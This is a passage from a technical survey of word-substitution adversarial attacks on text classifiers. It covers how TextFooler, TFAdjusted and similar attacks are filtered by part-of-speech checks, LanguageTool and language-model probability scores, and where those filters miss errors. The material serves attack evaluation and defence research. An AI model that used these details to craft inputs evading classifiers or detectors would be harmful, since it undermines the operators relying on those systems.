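This probably happened in one of TextFooler's outputs, where "social texture and realism" became "social textures and lifelike". "Realism" is a noun and "lifelike" is an adjective, so the check should have rejected the change, even with its exception for swaps between nouns and verbs. But another noun usually follows "textures and", so the tagger may have labelled "lifelike" as one. Jin and colleagues got an even plainer example when they turned off the sentence-similarity constraint to measure its effect. "Their computer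 animated faces are very expressive" became "their computer animated faces are very diction". If the part-of-speech check was still on, as their description implies, the tagger must have mislabelled either "expressive" or "diction". "Diction" is more likely, because the word after "very" is usually an adjective or adverb.

Fine tags have the same problem, and they give the tagger more distinctions to get wrong. Saxena's fine version changed "falsehoods pile up" to "falsehoods heaps up", and later in the same sentence changed "stifling" to "stifle". The correct fine tags differ within each pair, so the tagger mislabelled at least one word in each, unless the program had a fault elsewhere.

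Replacing one word can also change the part-of-speech tags of its neighbours. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports two outliers in which a single substitution changed the tags of five and eight words. Some of these changes may be correct, because one word can alter the structure of a whole sentence. A check of only the replaced word's tag will miss changes to the other tags, whether or not they are correct.

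Tagging errors and mistakes in the surrounding code can also remove good candidates. TextAttack takes the replacement's label from the first occurrence of that word in the tagged stretch of text. If an attack replaces "fair" with "fine" in "The fine seemed fair", the code compares the label of the first "fine", a noun, with that of the adjective "fair" and rejects a correct substitution.

### Measured effects

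The HotFlip, TextFooler and BAE papers do not report a run that removes only the part-of-speech check. Jin and colleagues removed the word ranking and the similarity constraint in separate tests. Morris and colleagues removed a grammar checker and two similarity constraints one at a time. These experiments therefore cannot show how much the part-of-speech check improves the text or how many successful attacks it prevents.

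Saxena compared coarse and fine part-of-speech tags in an attack that uses only the classifier's final label, not a confidence score. In six tests, covering short and long film reviews and three types of classifier, moving from coarse to fine tags lowered the success rate by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The largest fall was for BERT on short reviews, from 53.2% to 49.2%. Against Google's commercial text classifier, the success rate stayed at 78.3%.

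The drops are small, probably because the attack could often find another candidate in the right form, as it did with "chuckles". The finer check also reduced the number of queries by 10–16%, because it left fewer candidates to try.

The gain in grammaticality was also modest. Saxena asked people to rate the grammaticality of short reviews from 1 to 5, using 100 altered examples. The originals averaged 4.5, the texts made with fine tags 4.3 and those made with coarse tags 4.1. Fine tags halved the loss, but Saxena gives no margin of error, and a difference of 0.2 could partly reflect chance. Jin and colleagues used a looser filter against the same type of classifier on the same collection of reviews, and found a loss of only 0.21. Their judges and altered texts were different, so the two results don't show which filter is better.

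Coarse and fine tags preserved meaning about equally well. Saxena's judges assigned the original and altered texts the same sentiment 92% of the time with coarse tags and 93% with fine ones. On a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), they rated closeness in meaning at 0.86 with coarse tags and 0.88 with fine ones. The small difference is unsurprising, because a finer tag restricts the replacement's form but hardly restricts its meaning.

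## Rule-based grammar checkers

A rule-based grammar checker searches the whole altered text for known mistakes, so it can flag errors that a part-of-speech check misses. A part-of-speech check compares a new word only with the word it replaces, so it can accept "can't compares" because "compare" and "compares" are both verbs. Attack researchers usually use LanguageTool as their grammar checker. Its developers built it to help people correct their own writing, and some of their design choices suit that purpose better than filtering machine-altered text.

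### How LanguageTool finds errors

LanguageTool splits a text into sentences and each sentence into tokens (words and punctuation marks). It gives each token one or more part-of-speech tags and uses the context to remove some of them. It then compares the tagged sentence with its rules and raises an alert wherever a rule matches. Naber's (2003) thesis described an early version of this design, which also grouped words into chunks such as noun phrases.

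The English version of LanguageTool has thousands of hand-written rules. The rules describe mistakes, so a sentence that matches none of them passes, however bad it is. The *Development Overview*, LanguageTool's guide for rule writers, includes a rule that looks for "bed" or "bat" before "English" or "attitude" and suggests "bad", so it flags "Sorry for my bed English".

Another rule in the guide uses tags to match "has" or "have" followed by a verb in the base form, present tense or past tense. It suggests the past participle, so it should catch "She has went home". The rule makes an exception if the second word could also be a past participle, an adjective, an adverb or an uncountable noun. Exceptions like this reduce false alarms but also let some real mistakes through. Without the exception, the rule could flag "They have light hair", but with it, the rule misses "They have light the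 candles" as long as "light" keeps its adjective tag.

Rules also depend on word order. A rule that matches "a" directly before a plural noun catches "a grates" but misses "a simple wooden boxes". Rule writers can let a pattern skip words, but the rule might then flag the correct phrase "a man who sells boxes".

LanguageTool can also use statistics to find words that people often confuse. LanguageTool's *Finding errors using n-gram data* gives the example "This is there last chance to escape". The program compares the probabilities of three-word sequences containing "there", such as "is there last", with those of the same sequences containing "their". The probabilities come from a very large Google collection of word sequences. If "their" is sufficiently more probable, the program reports an error.

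This check covers only listed pairs of words, and each pair has its own factor that determines how much more probable the alternative must be. For one pair in LanguageTool's *Adding ngram Data Rules*, raising the factor from 10 to 1,000 reduced false alarms from 5 to 2 but increased missed errors from 11 to 42. The guide prioritizes avoiding false alarms. As a rule of thumb, the program should accept at least 99% of correct uses, but a pair may still be suitable if the program misses almost half of the incorrect ones.

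These priorities suit proofreading, where frequent false alarms would annoy writers. An attack's filter needs the opposite priorities, because a false alarm often removes only one candidate out of many, while a missed error can end up in the finished text.

### Turning alerts into a constraint

TextAttack turns LanguageTool into a yes-or-no test by counting alerts. If *E*(*x*) is the number of alerts for the original text and *E*(*x′*) the number for the altered one, the change passes when

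$$E(x') - E(x) \le \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ defaults to zero, so the constraint rejects any increase. By default, the constraint compares each candidate with the original text, even after several replacements.

The code counts every alert equally, but LanguageTool checks style and spelling as well as grammar, according to language_tool_python, the Python package that connects it to TextAttack. A correct but rare word missing from the spelling dictionary can therefore count as much as a grammar error like "they does".

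Only the total number of alerts matters, so an attack can add a new alert if it removes an old one. For example, LanguageTool should flag "briliant" in the review "The acting is briliant and you want to know more". If an attack replaces that word with "superb", it can also change "know" to "knew" without increasing the total. An attack has more such opportunities when the original text contains many typos.

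The statistical check for confused words probably doesn't run in TextAttack's default setup. It needs about 8 GB of data files that LanguageTool's standard download doesn't include, and the constraint's code doesn't load them.

### Errors in the output of two attacks

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on the successful outputs of TextFooler and GeneticAttack, their name for the genetic-algorithm attack by Alzantot and colleagues. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

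The TextFooler figure combines different kinds of text. The share of texts with new errors was 61.2% for Yelp business reviews and 52.8% for IMDB film reviews, which are often several paragraphs long. It was 28.3% for MR, which consists of film-review sentences averaging 20 words, and 26.7% for SNLI and 20.1% for MNLI, which both consist of sentence pairs. Length probably explains much of the difference, because a long text needs more replacements and a single new alert is enough to count it as having new errors.

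All seven kinds of error counted in the discussion of part-of-speech checks became at least ten times more frequent. The table gives the count for each kind, with both attacks combined.

| Error | Example from an altered text | Alerts in originals | Alerts in altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| "-ing" form directly after a pronoun | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
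| "A" before a plural | "a grates" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "can't" and similar words | "can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun directly after "it" | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| Missing or misspelled verb after words like "can" | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

Fluent writers seldom make these mistakes, which supports the paper's claim that the attacks leave unusual traces. But LanguageTool detects only mistakes for which it has a rule, so the counts would omit any other mistake, however often the attacks made it.

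An alert can be right even when the suggested correction is wrong. For "a grates, lanky flick", LanguageTool suggested "a grate", "a gratis" or "grates", though the original word was "grating". These suggestions would be useless to a writer, but they don't affect the constraint, which uses only the number of alerts.

### A stricter version of TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but applies stricter constraints. It rejects any candidate that adds a LanguageTool alert, and it sets higher minimums for two kinds of cosine similarity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

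They used human ratings to choose the two limits. Crowd workers rated whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these ratings to set a minimum similarity of 0.9 between word embeddings, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. The researchers then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. They chose 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

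They did not calibrate LanguageTool in the same way. They recommended asking judges whether an alteration had introduced grammatical errors, but preferred automatic checking because grammar follows rules. The study therefore has human ratings of meaning and suspicion but not of grammaticality.

The new constraints cut the attack's success rates against BERT classifiers on the five datasets from between 85.0% and 95.1% to between 5.3% and 14.8%, with drops of 71 to 88 percentage points. In a random sample of ten MR sentences, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In that sentence, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits".

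Judges rated whether the meaning was the same on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed. The average rating also rose, from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR.

Constraints affected the attack success rate far more than the search method did. On MR, replacing TextFooler's search with the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under TextFooler's constraints and from 10.6% to 12.0% under TFAdjusted's. The genetic algorithm needed over 40 times as many queries.

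LanguageTool found new grammatical errors in 0% of TFAdjusted's outputs on all five collections. This result was guaranteed, because LanguageTool was also the filter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* concludes that no change by TFAdjusted can introduce a grammatical error, but that would follow only if LanguageTool caught every error. LanguageTool's counts also differ from the judgments of 378 human raters, which a later section covers.

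### Whether readers noticed the changes

Morris and colleagues tested suspicion separately by showing crowd workers a shuffled mix of original and altered MR sentences and asking whether each was real or computer-altered. Workers who could not tell the difference would be right about 50% of the time.

With TextFooler's sentences, workers were right in 69.2% of their judgments. In 1,000 judgments of altered sentences, they called the sentence altered 570 times and real the other 43% of the time. They also called the sentence altered in 186 of 1,000 judgments of originals, so they were right 75.4% of the time when they called a sentence altered.

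Workers' accuracy fell to 58.8% in the test with TFAdjusted's sentences. If they wrongly marked originals as altered equally often in both tests, they marked only about 36% of TFAdjusted's sentences as altered, down from 57%.

This improvement cannot be credited to LanguageTool alone, because the similarity limits changed at the same time. TFAdjusted also replaced fewer words than TextFooler, an average of 11.1% versus 18.9% in the comparison of search methods. It succeeded on only about one in ten MR sentences, so the judges probably saw sentences in which a small change was enough to fool the classifier. Repeating the test without the grammar check would have shown how much LanguageTool contributed.

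The stricter filters made little difference when the altered texts were used as training data. From 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Training with TextFooler's examples added slightly lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack. The difference in accuracy may be due as much to the number of examples as to their quality.

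### Which constraint stopped the attack

To find out why the attack success rate fell, Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's three stricter constraints one at a time. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Collection | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without grammar check | Without sentence limit | Without word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
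| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 44.4 | 82.7 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 |

(For MNLI, the paper's main results give TFAdjusted 14.8%, slightly more than in this test.)

Removing the word-embedding limit had by far the largest effect, raising attack success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%, and the largest increase from removing it on any dataset was 1.8 points. The drop in attack success therefore comes mostly from requiring similar meaning, although the paper's abstract attributes it to better preservation of "semantics and grammaticality".

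The last column shows that a grammar check does little to stop an attack with a wide choice of words. Those runs still used LanguageTool and the strict sentence limit, yet the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler. It may have done better because it had no minimum word similarity, or because the two attacks measured sentence similarity with different encoders.

Removing LanguageTool had little effect, possibly because the candidates that met the strict similarity limits contained few errors, because the attack easily found replacements for the candidates LanguageTool rejected, or because LanguageTool missed most of the errors. The test measured only the attack's success, not the quality of the texts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

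### Verb forms that LanguageTool misses

Chiang and Lee tested the possibility that LanguageTool was missing errors. They had read through TFAdjusted's outputs and found many verbs in the wrong form. To measure how well LanguageTool catches such errors, they took 1,039 items from AG-News, a collection of news headlines and summaries, in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes. They then changed the verbs by a fixed procedure:

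- Third-person singular verbs in the present tense took the base form, so "misses" became "miss".
- Past-tense verbs took the "-ing" form, so "won" became "winning".
- All other verb forms took the third-person singular present, so "hire" became "hires".

The procedure changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. If each reported error marked a different changed verb, LanguageTool caught about 22% of the changed verbs.

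That figure is approximate. The true rate would be lower if one wrong verb triggered two alerts. Some changes were also less clearly wrong than others. In one item, "won the gold medal" became "winning the gold medal" and "set a world record" became "sets a world record". The second phrase is wrong only in the context of the item. Excluding such cases would probably improve LanguageTool's results somewhat.

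LanguageTool also missed wrong verb forms after "to", which is harder to excuse because Morris and colleagues had found 123 alerts for that kind of mistake. It raised no alert for an item that began "IBM to hires even more new workers" and later contained "plans to has". An exception for plural nouns, as in "new hires", might explain why the rule did not catch "hires", but "has" cannot be a noun. The two studies may also have used different versions of LanguageTool.

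### Why strict similarity limits favour these errors

The similarity limits make this weakness more important. In the embeddings that TextFooler and TFAdjusted use, different forms of one word tend to be very close together, often closer than true synonyms, so "recommends" may be nearer to "recommend" than "commend" is.

Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold separates suitable synonyms from other replacements, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This metric combines the share of accepted words that are suitable with the share of suitable words that the threshold accepts. Perfect separation scores 1.0, and random separation scores 0.5 in their setup.

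| Replacements to separate from suitable synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense of the word | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word, or words derived from it | 0.433 |

A similarity threshold removes antonyms and random words well, but it does worse than chance at separating other forms of the same word from synonyms, because these forms tend to be more similar to the original. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore tends to remove good synonyms before it removes wrong verb forms.

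Sentence similarity has the same bias. Chiang and Lee compared six kinds of replacement and found that replacing a word with another form of itself changed the sentence embedding least. The coarse part-of-speech check generally accepts these changes too, so LanguageTool is the only constraint likely to reject the ungrammatical ones.

LanguageTool may remove few of the bad candidates. Suppose ten candidates pass the similarity limits and seven of them are wrong verb forms. If LanguageTool catches 22% of the seven, about 5.5 remain alongside the three good candidates, so wrong forms still make up almost 65% of the list, down from 70%.

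To avoid picking convenient examples, Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful TFAdjusted attacks on AG-News in a public collection. In one, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". In the other, "goods" became "wares" and "export tax subsidies" became "export taxation subsidies". Three of the four replacements are inflected or derived from the original word, and the first two are plainly ungrammatical. Two texts are too few to show how common the problem is, but one would expect these errors from this combination of constraints.

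TFAdjusted's remaining success rates of 5% to 15% therefore probably include some invalid attacks. A classifier that fails on "world oil marketed" has a weakness to wrong word endings rather than to synonyms.

### False alarms

LanguageTool can also flag correct text, especially text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. The MR sentences are entirely in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation, as in "a ho-hum affair , always watchable yet hardly memorable". Morris and colleagues note that LanguageTool has difficulty parsing some of them. LanguageTool's patterns ignore case by default, but rule writers can make them case-sensitive, and a spell checker may not recognise a name in lower case. Unusual spacing may also prevent a rule from matching, so LanguageTool can miss errors in the same text.

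Most false alarms cancel out when an attack subtracts the original text's alerts from the altered version's. If LanguageTool wrongly flags a film's title in the original, it will normally flag it in the altered version too. False alarms about the replacement word do not cancel, so a good but unusual synonym can fail the check. Under TFAdjusted's strict limits, removing the grammar check raised the attack's success by no more than 1.8 points, so wrong rejections cannot have reduced it much.

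A defender does not have the original text, so they cannot discount alerts that a checker would also raise on the original. Chiang and Lee describe running LanguageTool on all 7,600 items in the AG-News test set and keeping those without errors. If the 1,039 items they kept came from the full set, LanguageTool raised at least one alert on about 86% of ordinary news items. Some of these alerts were probably justified, because the collection contains damaged text, such as "#36;10 million" for a dollar amount. Even so, a defence that rejected every text with an alert would be useless on this collection.

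Informal writing causes similar problems. Reviews and chat messages contain slang, missing apostrophes and typos, and LanguageTool may flag many of these correctly. But these alerts don't show whether someone altered the text to fool a classifier.

### Newer tests

Researchers still use TFAdjusted as a source of high-quality altered text. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector for word-substitution attacks, uses TFAdjusted as one of four test attacks and describes it as TextFooler with added fluency and grammar constraints. If many TFAdjusted outputs contain wrong verb forms, a detector may do well on them partly by recognising bad grammar, and its results would be weaker evidence of how it handles fluent substitutions.

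Grammatical error correction models are a possible alternative to hand-written rules. They correct a sentence, and the number of changes can serve as an error count. Because they learn from examples, they do not need a separate rule for each mistake, but they may have other weaknesses. In *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, Raina, Lu and Gales (2022) ask whether a universal attack, a single alteration that works on many texts, can fool the systems that grade language learners' writing.

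*Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) tests programs that score a corrected sentence without a human correction to compare it with. Attacks designed for one scorer usually worked only on that scorer. For example, an attack on a scorer named SOME failed against the others. Ranking the outputs under each scorer and averaging the ranks lowered the adversarial systems' ranking.

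Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 work measures how many errors a current grammar checker or correction model finds in the output of word-substitution attacks. But the result for combined scorers suggests that LanguageTool would work better alongside a second check with different weaknesses. For example, a check on fine part-of-speech tags could catch many of the wrong word endings that LanguageTool misses.

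## How well sentence probability predicts acceptability judgments

LanguageTool can flag only the mistakes for which it has rules. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so its score can also reflect errors that no rule covers. How useful the score is depends on how closely it follows readers' judgments. Researchers have measured this on natural sentences, bad translations and textbook examples, usually to answer questions about language rather than to test filters.

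### Why a good sentence can be improbable

The probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence picked at random will be exactly that one, which is tiny for almost any sentence. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, cite a sentence about hunting from the British National Corpus, which contains almost five million sentences. Crowd workers rated the sentence's naturalness 3.69 out of 4 on average. The sentence occurs once in the corpus and would be very unlikely to turn up in another of the same size, so its probability must be far below one in five million.

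A fixed cutoff on raw probability cannot define grammatical English. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most a million sentences can have a probability of one in a million or more. Any cutoff above zero therefore admits only a finite number of sentences, but English has no limit on its number of grammatical sentences.

Several things lower a sentence's probability without making it ungrammatical. One is length, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Joining two good sentences with "and" usually produces another good sentence, but its probability may be little more than the product of their probabilities. Rare words also lower the probability. "I saw a yak" is about as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable.

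Plausibility also affects a sentence's probability. Hu and colleagues point out that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write about a man more often than about someone named Cordelia. Context affects it too. A model is likely to give "yak" a higher probability after a paragraph about Tibetan farming than after one about London flats, although the sentence's grammar is the same in both.

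### Correcting for length and word frequency

Perplexity already corrects for length, because it averages over tokens, but a rare word still raises it. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for both. Pauls and Klein proposed it in 2012 for a different task, and Lau, Clark and Lappin applied it to acceptability. For a sentence *s* of *n* words,

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P_M(s) - \log P_u(s)}{n}$$

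where $P_M(s)$ is the probability that the language model gives the sentence. $P_u(s)$ is the product of the words' separate probabilities, estimated from how often each word occurs in a large collection of text. Hu and colleagues show that the same quantity can be written as an average over the words:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_M(w_i \mid w_{<i})}{P(w_i)}$$

Each term compares a word's probability in context with its probability regardless of context. A word that fits its context well has a high term even if it is rare.

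The following example uses invented probabilities. Suppose a model gives "I", "saw" and "a" probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2 in context, and 0.01, 0.0005 and 0.02 on their own. The table shows the results for three different final words.

| Sentence | Last word in context | Last word on its own | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 38 | 2.88 |
| I saw a yak | 0.00001 | 0.0000002 | 178 | 2.70 |
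| I saw a cats | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 178 | 1.55 |

"Yak" is 500 times less likely than "cat" in this position, so replacing "cat" with "yak" raises the perplexity from 38 to 178. But "yak" is also 250 times rarer in general, so SLOR falls only slightly. On the logarithmic scale, SLOR removes almost 90% of the penalty.

"I saw a cats" has the same perplexity as "I saw a yak" because the model gives both last words the same probability. SLOR, which adjusts for word frequency, is much lower for "I saw a cats", because "cats" is a fairly common word and rarity doesn't explain its low probability here. A SLOR limit of 2 would accept "I saw a yak" and reject "I saw a cats", which no perplexity limit could do.

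The four language-model rules that Alzantot, Kuleshov, Jia, Guo and their colleagues used don't make this correction, so they treat a rare synonym the same as a common word in the wrong form if both lower the probability by the same amount.

### Ratings of machine-translated sentences

To test such scores, Lau and colleagues needed sentences that ranged from good to terrible. For their 2016 study, they used Google Translate to translate 600 sentences from the British National Corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and then back into English. They kept 500 sentences translated through each language and 500 originals, which made 2,500 sentences of 8 to 25 words. The sentence about hunting scored 3.00 after translation through Spanish and 1.18 after translation through Japanese, which changed its ending to "firepower they were fatal".

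Crowd workers rated how natural the sentences were. Some chose between two options, some among four, and some used a sliding scale. The average ratings from any two of these formats had a correlation of at least 0.92, so the format made little difference. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) Sentence length also had little effect on the ratings, with a correlation of −0.13 on the four-point scale.

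The researchers trained several language models on about 100 million words each. They repeated the test with translated Wikipedia sentences in English, German, Spanish and Russian, and with 133 examples from a syntax textbook. The table shows correlations with the average human rating for some of these sentence sets. The first three rows are for a recurrent neural network, which was usually the best model on translated text. The results for the textbook examples come from models trained on Wikipedia.

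| Score | British National Corpus | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia | Textbook examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Average log-probability per word | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SLOR | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Best result for any model and score | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| One person's rating against the average of the others | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

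The second row is the closest to a perplexity filter, since perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average. On the British National Corpus, also correcting for word frequency, as SLOR does, raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.53. SLOR therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings (the square of the correlation), compared with about 44% for a single person's ratings.

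The recurrent network did much worse on the textbook examples, which are mostly under ten words long and often contain a single error. One of the simplest models, which predicts each word from the one before it, got the best result there. It worked best with a score that uses only the least likely word in the sentence, corrected for frequency. That score was among the weaker ones on the translated sentences.

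A short sentence altered by a word-substitution attack is probably more like the textbook examples than like a bad translation, because only one or two of its words are wrong. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 on translated text may therefore overstate how well SLOR would predict acceptability judgments of attacked sentences.

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, challenged the 2016 study's conclusions about grammar. Lappin and Lau summarise their results and reply to them in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*. Sprouse and colleagues trained the recurrent network on the British National Corpus and scored three new collections with SLOR. The correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for examples from a linguistics journal, 0.55 for examples from the textbook used in the 2016 study, and 0.44 for the 120 possible orderings of Chomsky's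 five words. The 2016 study, with the same training text, had found a correlation of only 0.23 on its own selection from the textbook, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of examples.

The critics also compared the network with linguists' published yes-or-no judgments, which matched the crowd ratings far better, with correlations of 0.71 on the journal examples and 0.87 on the textbook examples. Lappin and Lau object that these judgments come from people, not from a rival model of grammar. Their objection is fair in a debate about theories of language, but the comparison is still informative for a filter, which needs to predict how readers will react.

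### Newer models and the limits of human agreement

No score can match human ratings perfectly, because people disagree with one another. The 2020 study by Lau and colleagues, which used 250 translated and original Wikipedia sentences, estimated how much agreement to expect in two ways:

- Comparing one randomly chosen rating of each sentence with the average of the others gave a correlation of 0.75. This is how well a single person predicts the general opinion.
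- Splitting the raters of each sentence into two halves and comparing the averages gave 0.92. This is how stable the general opinion is.

The researchers removed outliers from the ratings before calculating both estimates, which makes agreement look better than it was. With the outliers included, the estimates were 0.66 and 0.88.

The best model without access to context was a version of BERT, with a correlation of 0.70. Lau and colleagues call this human-level performance, and it lies between the two estimates for a single person. But it is well below both 0.88 and 0.92, so the raters as a group agreed on a good deal that BERT's score did not capture.

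BERT's score is also not a true sentence probability. BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, and the products of these predicted probabilities do not add up to 1 over all sentences. The score is still useful. Among the models that process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, the best correlation without context was 0.61, achieved by a much smaller network that combined a language model with a model of the text's topic.

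Context affected people and models differently. People's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale even when the context came from an unrelated article, probably because the extra reading took up some of their attention. Context from the right article also raised the ratings overall. Ratings given with the right context still correlated at 0.94 with ratings given without context, so the ranking of the sentences hardly changed.

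GPT-2 depended on context much more. When the model scored each sentence alone, its average log-probability had a correlation of 0.33 with the ratings people gave after reading the right context. The correlation rose to 0.60 when GPT-2 also had the preceding sentences. A perplexity filter that uses GPT-2 on isolated sentences may therefore measure their acceptability poorly.

Capitalization may be part of the trouble, since the test sentences were all in lower case and GPT-2 was trained on text with normal capitals. A version of BERT trained on lower-case text beat the ordinary version by 0.05 to 0.07. The MR film reviews are also in lower case.

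### Matched pairs and unrelated sentences

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation of why probability follows grammar in some comparisons and not in others. In their account, a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it grammatically. With a small probability *ε* the writer makes an error, which can take any of *K* forms. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then close to the probability of its message. A sentence with one error has roughly the probability of its intended message multiplied by *ε*/*K*. For a grammatical sentence *g* and an ungrammatical one *u*, with messages $m_g$ and $m_u$, this gives

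$$\log P(g) - \log P(u) \approx \big[\log P(m_g) - \log P(m_u)\big] + \log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The last term is always positive and favours the grammatical sentence. If both sentences express the same message, the term in brackets is zero and the grammatical sentence should have the higher probability. If the messages differ, the term in brackets can be a large positive or negative number.

Suppose writers make an error once in 100 sentences and the error can take ten forms. The last term is then the logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the grammatical sentence describes something so unusual that its message is 20 nats less probable than the ungrammatical sentence's, the ungrammatical sentence is still more probable by about 13 nats. So "He went to the store herself" could have a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", even under a model that has learned the rule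 about pronouns.

The account leads to three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Most are minimal pairs, which differ in one grammatical feature, as in "A moon emerges" and "A moon emerge". For English they used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024.

The first prediction was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be related. Across the pairs, their log-probabilities were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. If probability reflected grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have scored close to zero.

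The second prediction concerned human ratings. Errors that lowered a sentence's probability more also tended to lower its ratings more. This relationship was weaker for English pairs that were less alike in meaning, as the account predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend of that kind. The ratings covered far fewer sentences than the first test, with 1,883 English pairs and 213 Chinese pairs before the least similar ones were removed.

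To test the third prediction, the researchers pooled the English sentences from all the pairs and measured how well a score separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They tried five scores, including raw log-probability, the average per token and SLOR. The average and SLOR did best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75 with either model. Within minimal pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time.

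The gap between 75% and 80% is smaller than one might expect from the theory, but the two figures come from partly different collections, and 75% is the upper limit for the pooled test. A filter with one threshold also has a harder task than scoring the grammatical sentence higher in most pairs, because it has to accept nearly all harmless text. If the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.75 that rejected 5% of the grammatical sentences would catch only about a quarter of the ungrammatical ones. If it rejected 1%, it would catch 8 or 9%.

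Llama-3-70B stayed below the same limit, even though it has more than 500 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2. Further training can make a model better at grammar, but a good model should still give common messages higher probabilities than rare ones. Hu and colleagues note the apparent contradiction that current models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical text poorly.

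One alternative is to prompt a model to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues argue that this underestimates models' grammatical ability, since a correct answer also depends on interpreting the question and the word "grammatical".

### What this means for relative and absolute limits

An attack that limits how far probability can fall from the original text to the altered one compares a matched pair, or something close to it. If the replacement keeps the meaning, the probability of the message largely cancels out, and the remaining difference reflects grammar and word choice. This cancellation doesn't happen when a defender applies one perplexity limit to every incoming text. Relative limits therefore have a sounder basis than absolute ones, though they also have two weaknesses.

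The cancellation fails when a replacement changes the message, as when "tender" replaces "chewy". If the new message is more common, the resulting increase in probability can also hide a small grammatical error.

The other weakness is that a filter's task differs from a minimal-pair test. In the test, one of the two sentences is known to be wrong, and the model only has to identify it. An attack's filter starts from a sentence that is usually acceptable and needs a threshold for how far the probability may fall. A rare synonym and a grammatical error can cause exactly the same fall, as "yak" and "cats" did above. Subtracting the change in the word's own frequency, as SLOR does, would help distinguish the two.

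### Sentences on which the models disagree

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) deliberately looked for sentences that would expose particular models' mistakes, which the studies described so far did not do. They compared nine language models, ranging from counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they were more likely to come across in speech or writing. This question is closer to probability than to grammar, which should help the models.

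On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models nearly always preferred the same sentence and predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then searched Reddit comments for pairs on which two models disagreed. On these pairs, the models clearly differed in accuracy, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched people's choices best. Six of the nine models scored significantly below the limit set by how much the participants agreed with one another.

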